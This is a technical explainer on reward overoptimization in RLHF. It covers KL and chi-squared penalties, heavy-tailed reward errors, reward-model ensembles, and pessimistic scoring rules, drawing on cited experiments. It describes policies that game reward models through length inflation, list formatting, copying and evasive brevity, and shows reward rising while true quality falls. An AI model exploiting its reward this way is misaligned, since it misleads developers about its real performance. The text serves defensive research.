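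For example, suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with the same KL divergence as before, 0.08 nats. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses gains about as much proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The more extreme the exploit, the less KL divergence the same gain requires. The policy's true quality hardly changes, because nearly all its responses are the same as the reference policy's. If the probability of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

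Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that budget, but training might not find it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering the KL coefficient towards zero raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. Independence is the weak point, as they acknowledge, so light tails don't make a weak penalty safe. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, makes errors that depend on the answer, and the gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

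Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Its scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would score highly. The best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Neither model showed extreme exploits that a policy could reach with little KL divergence, but the search covered only short texts and a later reward model could behave differently.

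Some developers adjust the KL coefficient during training to hold the divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed errors would make this dangerous. Once the policy has reached the KL target, it can still increase its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse. They recommend a reward with light tails or an upper limit, such as the capped reward that Fu and colleagues used. A cap limits the reward from an exploit, but the reward then no longer reflects differences between responses near or above the cap.

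### Constraints based on the training data

A better constraint would penalize the policy for moving to where the reward model is unreliable. One candidate is the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities where KL divergence uses its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, which some authors halve, where C is the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. In the example above, C is about 100 for both the policy with the friendly phrase and the policy with the exploit, so the chi-squared divergence penalizes them about equally, whereas KL divergence penalizes the exploit far less than the phrase. The chi-squared divergence still penalizes the harmless phrase, however.

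*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) gives a reason to prefer this measure. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C · ε, or 10ε when C = 100. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee, because it can be tiny even when the new policy makes a few responses vastly more likely than the reference policy does.

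One method adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty to limit more tightly how much the policy can favour a response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coefficient is 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11.

In an example adapted from the paper, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It also gives two rare responses with probability 0.005 each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All its other responses are worth 0. The comparisons include neither rare response, and the reward model swaps their scores. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the bad rare response 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.255. With the chi-squared term at the same coefficient, it gives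 that response 3% of the time and earns 0.47. Without that term, even the best KL coefficient, about 0.22, yields only 0.42, because a KL penalty strong enough to suppress the bad rare response also limits how often the policy gives the safe one.

#### What the theory says about the coefficient

Huang and colleagues' analysis bounds the loss by a sum that includes two terms pulling in opposite directions:

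β · C* + ε² / β

Here β is the coefficient of their combined penalty, and C* is the value of C for the policy that the developer hopes to match. The first term is the loss from holding back good responses, and the second is the loss from trusting the reward model's errors. The sum is smallest at β = ε / √C*. Doubling or halving β from there raises the sum by 25%, and a β ten times too large or too small makes it about five times as large. Since ε² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, four times as much data halves the best β. Developers can't calculate this value directly because nobody knows C* in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best coefficient from data.

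Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a rule with a quantity that developers can estimate. They subtract λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward, with

λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses and r is its correlation with the true reward on them. A correlation of 0.6 gives λ = 0.8σ, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.44σ. Maximizing this objective maximizes a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same result. The rule does not convert into a KL coefficient. In their own RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues still searched over values from σ down to a ten-thousandth of σ.

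#### How much these constraints gained over KL

That experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward, and the scores are medians over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so nearly all the benefit came from having a well-tuned penalty of either kind.

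Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO, which has an implicit KL penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| Coefficient | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
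| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the two methods perform almost equally. The chi-squared method degrades much less when the coefficient is too low or training runs too long. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger constraint, since its policy stayed closer to the reference policy at the same coefficient. A developer who can tune DPO well should expect little improvement in peak quality from switching.

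The theory also assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the comparisons. Barla and colleagues note that this is often false. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. Distance from the reference policy is then a poor indicator of which responses the reward model was trained on.

Dai and colleagues avoid this assumption by modelling the comparison data directly. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses it was trained on. If the policy chooses a token with a predicted probability below 0.0001, that choice gets a very low value during training. Other choices keep their normal value, however far they are from the reference policy. The second output adds almost no compute.

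The test picks out responses that the reward model judges less accurately. In one run with a simulated gold reward, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses passed the test and on 58.1% when they failed it. Two repeat runs showed gaps of 9 and 16 percentage points. Policies that Dai and colleagues trained with several KL coefficients began to overoptimize at a smaller KL divergence than policies trained with the new constraint. In the GPT-4o comparison described earlier, the new method beat the starting model 57.5% of the time after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158. That comparison had no run with only a KL penalty, so it doesn't measure the gain over a well-tuned KL penalty. The method can also miss exploits made entirely of ordinary tokens, and it penalizes a good response for a single very unusual token.

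### What developers did in 2025

When a program can check answers, the reward is hard to fool, and some developers drop the KL penalty because they expect its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. They removed the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Mistral AI (2025), in *Magistral*, also removed it, reporting that the policy drifted substantially even with the penalty and that keeping a copy of the reference policy was not worth the compute.

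In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) instead limited the damage from preference rewards by using them only briefly. The final reinforcement-learning stage ran for 1,700 steps but used these rewards only in the last 400, because the developers had found that longer training on them could lead to exploitation. In one run, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. An earlier stage had a KL coefficient of only 0.001, which left the policy free to move during reasoning training. None of these reports is a controlled test of the KL term, so they show what developers judged worthwhile but not how much the penalty would have reduced quality.

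### Signs of a badly set penalty

A developer with an independent judge can check for the following signs during a run.

| What to check | Penalty may be too high | Penalty may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Levels off early at a small value | Keeps rising |
| Proxy reward | Barely rises | Keeps rising while the judge's ratings fall |
| Win rate against the starting model | Stays near 50% | Peaks during the run, then falls |
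| Response length | Stays close to the starting model's | Climbs towards the maximum allowed |
| Agreement between reward model and judge on new responses | Stays near the preference accuracy on held-out data | Falls towards 50% |

Length is the least reliable of these signs. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, unpenalized PPO pushed responses close to the maximum length and a KL penalty kept them shorter, but some tasks need longer answers. A win rate near 50% is also ambiguous, because it can result from too high a penalty or from a reward model that has learned nothing useful. The developer can check which by training again with a lower KL coefficient. If the judge's ratings improve, the penalty was too high. If the policy moves further from the reference policy and the ratings stay flat or fall, the reward model is the more likely problem.

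## Building an ensemble of reward models

Unlike a KL penalty, an ensemble gives the developer some evidence about whether the score for an unusual response is right. Similar scores from several reward models with different training are more likely to be right, while disagreement means that at least some of the models are wrong. The developer has to choose how many models to train, how to make them differ, and how to put their scores on one scale and combine them.

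### How many members

Averaging cancels only the errors that the members don't share. Suppose that each member's error has variance σ², and that a fraction ρ of this variance comes from errors common to all members. The average of k members then has an error with variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Three members remove 67% of the unshared part, four remove 75%, five remove 80%, and ten remove 90%. Adding members does not reduce the shared part.

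In experiments, too, small ensembles capture most of the benefit. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap in gold reward between three and four members but little difference between four and five (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used three members and suggest that more might add noise instead of useful variety (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*).

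If the developer uses the lowest score in the ensemble, adding members makes the ensemble more cautious. With independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average 0.85σ too low with three members, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. Members tend to disagree more about unfamiliar responses, so each added member lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses more than those of equally good familiar ones.

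### Making the members differ

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed for each member. Coste and colleagues gave every member the same comparisons and settings, so only the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data differed. They did not divide the comparisons among the members, because reward models perform worse when they train on less data.

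Reward models differ more from each other when they come from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter T5 reward models to judge summaries, and all had a preference accuracy close to 71%. When two of these models each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not. A policy would therefore learn very different things from reward models with similar preference accuracy.

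Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires fewer computing resources. It leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices that adjust them. Each ensemble member has its own set of these matrices, called an adapter. But the members may end up too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly early in training, and that it was then hard to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

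They added a term to the training loss that encourages the adapters to differ. It favours adapters whose matrices, when stacked, have more independent directions, because identical adapters would add none. With this term, disagreement among the adapters rose more gradually as the policy drifted. With Llama 2 7B, preference accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for five diversified ones. With a much smaller model, both ensembles reached 69.7%, against 69.4% for the single model. The ensembles did not lower accuracy in these tests, but the extra loss term slowed training.

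### Putting the scores on one scale

The training loss depends only on score differences, so ensemble members can have different zero points for the same prompt. This doesn't affect a policy trained on one member or on the average of several, but it can ruin the other combination rules.

Suppose one member scores a good response 2 and an exploit 4, while another scores them 12 and 9. The second member ranks the good response higher, but the minimum uses only the first member's scores because they are lower, so the exploit wins. Subtracting 10 from the second member's scores makes them 2 and −1. The minimum is then 2 for the good response and −1 for the exploit, so the good response wins. The average score favors the good response by 0.5 with or without the subtraction.

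Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

η · (r(A) + r(B))²

Here r(A) and r(B) are the member's scores for the two responses, and η is 0.01. The penalty pushes the two scores to sum to zero, which gives members roughly the same zero point for each prompt. The members' scores can still have different spreads. A member whose scores vary twice as much as the others' has twice the influence on the average, so developers should compare the spreads on ordinary responses before combining the scores.

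### Combining the scores

Let r₁ to r_k be the members' scores for one response. The common rules are:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Median: the middle score
- Minimum: the lowest score
- Mean minus variance: mean − λ · variance
- Mean minus standard deviation: mean − λ · standard deviation

The coefficient λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. In an invented example, five ensemble members score response A at 4, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and response B at 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table uses λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty and λ = 1 for the standard deviation penalty.

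| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus variance | −0.25 | 0.79 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.58 | 0.66 |

Only the mean ranks A higher. This is wrong if A exploits an error in the first member's scoring. But if A is an excellent response of a kind that only the first member learned to recognize, every other rule is wrong. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can avoid both errors.

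The choice of rule matters most when several members make the same error. In the earlier example, an ordinary response, a good one and a rare exploit have gold rewards of 0, 2 and −2. Suppose some of an ensemble's five members score the exploit at 6, and all other scores are correct. The table gives the optimal policy's expected gold reward at a KL coefficient of 0.5.

| Members that overrate the exploit | Mean | Median | Minimum |
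|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.52 | −1.87 | 1.69 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −1.87 | 1.69 |
| 5 | −1.87 | −1.87 | −1.87 |

Taking the minimum of the members' scores gives full protection as long as one member is right. The median fails once a majority is wrong, but the mean still works fairly well at that point.

Taking the minimum appears to have no drawback in this table because the members agree about the good response. Suppose instead that one member overrates the exploit and another scores the good response at 0. Under the minimum, the good response then scores no higher than the ordinary one, and the policy's expected gold reward stays at its initial 0.18, compared with 1.42 under the mean.

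### Gains with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with simulated preferences. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, ensembles of five proxy reward models, and comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

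In the main best-of-n experiment, each proxy reward model had 44 million parameters, and n went up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. The ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for single proxies. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

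These percentages are for the largest n, so the baseline includes any loss from sampling past the single proxies' best point. They also look larger than the improvement on a typical prompt. With noisy labels, an ensemble's choice of response had a higher gold reward than a single proxy's on only about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

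With PPO and no KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance across its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point without losing quality.

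That strong KL penalty did not give single proxies their best final result, however. Coste and colleagues also compared the methods with each at the KL coefficient that produced its highest final gold reward. In that comparison, the policy trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single proxies on 63% of prompts with noisy labels and 60% with clean ones. This is a fairer estimate of the benefit to a developer who can tune the KL penalty.

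Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps explain the results. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized their mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated.

### Gains with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot replies to build ensembles of five reward models, each with 3 billion parameters. The models in an ensemble differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. Each selected response was the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

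| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model, which averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. When the ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, different pretraining accounted for more than half of the gain on summaries but less than a third of the gain on replies. Using the minimum score was usually a little worse than using the mean. It was slightly better in some tests with the smallest summary models, where the members' individual errors were probably larger.

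PaLM 2, the more independent judge, also rated the ensembles' selections significantly higher than those of single models on both tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's gain over a single reward model depended heavily on the KL coefficient. With 220-million-parameter reward models for chatbot replies and a coefficient of 0.025, training against a single model gave a reward of −0.35 from the T5 judge, and training against the mean of five separately pretrained models gave 1.22, a difference of 1.57. But the single model did best at a coefficient of 0.1, with 1.43, and the ensemble at 0.05, with 1.75. With the best coefficient for each, the difference falls to 0.32, so about four fifths of the gain at 0.025 came from a poorly chosen coefficient.

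The ensembles did not remove all exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five large changes in the trained policies' responses that every member rewarded:

- Chatbot replies: the share formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human comparisons.
- Summaries of Reddit posts: they doubled in length.
- Summaries of Reddit posts: the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
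- News summaries trained for factual accuracy: they became much shorter.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy: they contained fewer numbers.

On the news task, both kinds of ensemble did little better than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

### Errors that every member shares

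Ensembles can fail this way because agreement is weak evidence that a score is right when a response is far from the training data. Members may draw the boundary between good and bad responses in slightly different places, so they disagree about responses near it. But if all of them learned that longer summaries are better, they will all give a very long summary a high score, and the ensemble may show little disagreement even where its members share a large error.

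Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem about the mean rule that separates these two cases. They treat each member as an independent draw from all the reward models a training procedure could produce, and r̄ is the average score over that population. As the number of members k grows, the gold reward of the policy optimal for the ensemble's mean approaches that of the policy optimal for r̄. The expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√k or faster, so quadrupling the number of members halves the bound on the gap.

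A large enough ensemble therefore leads to the best possible policy for the chosen KL coefficient if r̄ equals the gold reward, but if r̄ contains an error, the policy exploits it. Which errors remain in r̄ depends on what the developer varies between the reward models. If they share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, r̄ keeps any errors that come from the pretrained model. Varying the pretraining can average those out, but it leaves errors from the human comparisons.

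The theorem does not determine how many members are enough. Its bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute score and β is the KL coefficient. For m = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about five billion. The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it with actual ensembles.

The distinction between shared and unshared errors helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues. In the simulation, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and scored the policy. If it favoured long answers too much, the proxies would learn to do the same from its labels, but this would not count as an error when the gold model scored the policy. The reversed labels were random, so the members did not learn a consistent bias from them. People's choices, by contrast,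 slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and every member could learn to exaggerate those preferences.

Coste and colleagues mainly checked whether the gold reward fell, while Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how the responses changed. Judged only by whether the reward fell, the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, the T5 judge's reward fell for separately pretrained ensembles only when the members were the smallest models.

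Sample responses from the first paper also contain problems that a gold reward might miss. A policy trained with the variance penalty placed Seattle's main airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A small model could make this mistake without exploiting the reward model, but the error would still mislead a user who needed directions, even if the gold reward had risen.

Cautious rules for combining scores seem to help more when the ensemble's individual members are noisy. Using simulated labels and 350-million-parameter reward models, Zhai and colleagues found that their policy overoptimized the ensemble's mean but not the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They warn that this penalty may also suppress good responses only slightly outside the training data. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang,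 Chen and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between the two rules with three 7-billion-parameter members. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of model size.

### What an ensemble costs to run

Five small reward models add little to the resources needed to train a large policy. The five 44-million-parameter proxies in the main simulated experiment had 220 million parameters in total, about 16% of the policy's size. Five reward models as large as the policy would add much more. Zhang and colleagues could not run three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models during PPO because all of them had to be in memory.

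They compared ways to share parameters. If M is the number of parameters in the main network, L in a scoring layer and A in an adapter, then k members require:

- Separate models: k(M + L)
- One shared network with k scoring layers: M + kL
- One shared network with k LoRA adapters and scoring layers: M + kL + kA

The table applies these formulas to five members with 7 billion parameters each. It also includes weight averaging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their parameters. The adapter figure is based on training 1.25% of the parameters, as Zhai and colleagues did.

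| Version | Training | Parameters in memory when scoring | Passes through the network per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 5 pretraining and 5 fine-tuning runs | 35 billion | 5 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 5 fine-tuning runs | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | 5 sets of adapters | About 7.1 billion | 5 |
| Shared network | 1 fine-tuning run | Just over 7 billion | 1 |
| Weight averaging | 5 fine-tuning runs | 7 billion | 1 |

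LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Each adapter changes the network's internal activations, so every member still needs its own forward pass over the response. *Soft Specialists* (2026) describes how to run all the members in parallel with one copy of the main network. This uses the hardware more efficiently, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of members.

Separate pretraining is impractical for most developers of large models. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models, so others can reuse them at sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Their results also suggest trying a larger single reward model first. On summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models combined with the mean rule had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 85.3% for one 3-billion-parameter model. The ensemble had 3.85 billion parameters, so it took more compute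 to run without improving the result. On chatbot replies, the ensemble did slightly better than the larger model, 79.2% against 77.9%. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning did worse than the larger model on both tasks.

#### Sharing one network

Ahmed and colleagues tested a reward model with three scoring layers on one shared network, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The reward model and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. The gold reward was similar to that achieved with three separate reward models. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model was trained for three passes.

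However, ensemble members that share nearly everything have less room to differ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, LoRA adapters gave the best PPO results. They scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, against 4.20 for separate scoring layers. That difference is small, given reported uncertainties of about 0.1 on each score. The adapters also worked well only after the researchers had fully fine-tuned the shared network on part of the preference data, which adds a training run to the compute required.

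#### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint, and then averaged the models' weights. In their summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The language model that had labelled the training comparisons also decided which policy won, so errors in its preferences would not show up in this figure.

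With two members, weight averaging also led to higher reward than score averaging, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong. Ramé and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p, while averaging network weights gives it p². A quirk that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

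By the same calculation, weight averaging can also weaken useful features. A useful feature that half of the runs learn falls from a weight of 0.5 to 0.25, while an exploit that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1. Weight averaging also requires a common pretrained network, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained models generally does not produce a working model. It therefore cannot use separate pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization experiments.

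Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise the peak above the level for six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four added models were less accurate. They also found that the averaged model worked best with a lower KL coefficient than a single reward model did, so a developer who keeps the old coefficient may miss part of the gain. In a related approach, *UMM-RM* (2025) builds a reward model with several specialized subnetworks and then merges them.

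### Newer tests

Another way to vary pretraining, without pretraining new models, is to use models from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was also one of the evaluators. The reward for a solution to a mathematics problem was the average log-probability that the evaluators assigned to "Yes" when judging it.

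The average reward was smoother than the reward from one evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This is strong evidence that using evaluators from different model families does not guarantee protection, because the problems have known answers and accuracy can be measured without another model's judgement. But the evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, and the experiment used only the mean of their rewards. The minimum might have done better if at least one evaluator had kept recognizing the bad solutions.

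Developers can also use disagreement to decide when to seek better feedback. *AERO* (2026) does this with policies of up to 8 billion parameters and an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on one shared encoder. When the networks disagree, an 8-billion-parameter reward model can supply a new judgement. New feedback can correct an error that all the networks share, which no rule for combining their scores can do. But if they all give an exploit the same high score, there is no disagreement to prompt the developer to seek new feedback.

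## Choosing how pessimistic the reward should be

When the members of an ensemble disagree about a response, developers have to decide how much weight to give the low scores. They can subtract a penalty from the score each time they use it, which lets them choose a point between the mean and the minimum. Or they can fine-tune the reward model beforehand to give low scores to the responses that its own scores would select.

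### A formula for the penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive the size of the penalty from a game against an imagined opponent. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for one response. In an ensemble of k members, each member's score has probability 1/k. The opponent replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

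r_eff = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) )

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards the low rewards. Writing p in terms of Q* turns the total into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

Only the first part depends on Q, and it is smallest, at zero, when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

r_eff = −β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

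When β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change p, and the formula gives the mean of the members' scores. When β is close to zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst case, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the "mean minus variance" rule from the previous section with λ = 1/(2β). That section's example used λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1.

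Hahami and colleagues use the KL coefficient for β, so the developer chooses one number instead of two. They acknowledge that β then has two separate uses, limiting how far the policy drifts and limiting how far the opponent can distort the reward. A developer can multiply the β in the second use by a constant to get more or less pessimism at the same KL penalty. They also show that, without an opponent, a Bayesian average over the possible rewards leads to +β · log E[exp(r/β)], which scores uncertain responses above their mean reward. Developers choose pessimism because they expect the policy to find the reward model's errors.

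### How a penalty becomes harsher than any member's verdict

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two flag it. To put numbers on this, suppose that the eight score it at 3, the two score it at −1, and β is 0.2. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. The effective reward is

−0.2 · log( 0.8 · e⁻¹⁵ + 0.2 · e⁵ ) ≈ −0.68

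The two low scores determine almost the whole result. The variance of the ten scores is 2.56, so the normal formula subtracts 2.56/0.4 = 6.4 from the mean and gives −4.2. That is far below −1, the lowest score that any member gave. (Dividing by nine instead of ten when computing the variance, as Hahami and colleagues do, makes it −4.9.)

| β | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
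| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −4.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

The exact formula never goes below the minimum. The normal formula is slightly too lenient at β = 1, but it has fallen below the minimum by β = 0.4 and keeps falling as β shrinks, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. A normal distribution fitted to scores of 3 and −1 allows for a true reward of −5 or −10, even though no member gave a score below −1.

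This can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose all ten members score a second response at −2. Every member prefers the first response, but at β = 0.2 the normal formula gives the first −4.2 and the second −2. If both are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy would favour the second by about 60,000 to 1 with the normal formula, but the first by about 740 to 1 with the exact formula.

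High scores can also increase the variance, so the normal formula can penalize a good response more when most members score it very highly than when they score it merely well. If the eight members raise their scores from 3 to 5 and the other two still give −1, the mean rises from 2.2 to 3.8, but the normal formula's result falls from −4.2 to −10.6. The exact value stays at −0.68.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles. With few members, one unusually low score can dominate the exact formula, and the distribution's finer details are hard to estimate. But the variance is hard to estimate too. By their calculation, its relative error is about 71% with five members, and the same calculation gives 47% with ten. A developer could use the normal formula but replace any result below the ensemble's minimum with that minimum. This cap matters most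 at the low KL coefficients common in practice. At a coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used with PPO, the normal formula would score the example at about −126. They chose the variance penalty's coefficient separately, so they didn't test this setting.

#### Whether the uncertainty is the right size

The value λ = 1/(2β) is right only if the estimated uncertainty is calibrated, meaning it matches the size of the actual errors. With normally distributed errors, for example, the true reward should lie within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time. If the ensemble's standard deviation is half the true one, its variance is a quarter of the true variance, so the developer would need four times the coefficient to get the right penalty.

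Shared errors cause this kind of underestimate. If half of the error variance is common to all members, their scores differ only because of the other half. Doubling the penalty would correct its average size, but it would also double the penalty on responses where the members disagree for harmless reasons.

The training labels can also harm calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that once each preference is reduced to a single winner, the usual loss treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. They suggest keeping the strength of each preference and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A language-model judge can supply these strengths by stating its confidence. They did not test these suggestions in training. They also suspect that a hand-tuned λ partly makes up for badly calibrated ensembles.

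### When disagreement predicts poor quality

Even a calibrated penalty does little good if the uncertainty is unrelated to quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model to score quality and two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between the reward models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to fool one of the reward models. The fooled model gave similar scores to both sets, so its score alone would not have separated them.

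A linear relationship with disagreement accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in gold score among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones (the squares of the correlations). Disagreement can therefore flag a serious exploit but is nearly useless for choosing between two normal answers.

A penalty that applies to ordinary responses mostly adds noise to their scores. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty varies among the responses with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to score or quality. The penalized score's correlation with quality is then 11% lower than the original score's. If all these quantities are normally distributed, best-of-n sampling loses 11% of its gain in gold reward at every n. If the penalty's standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the loss is 2%.

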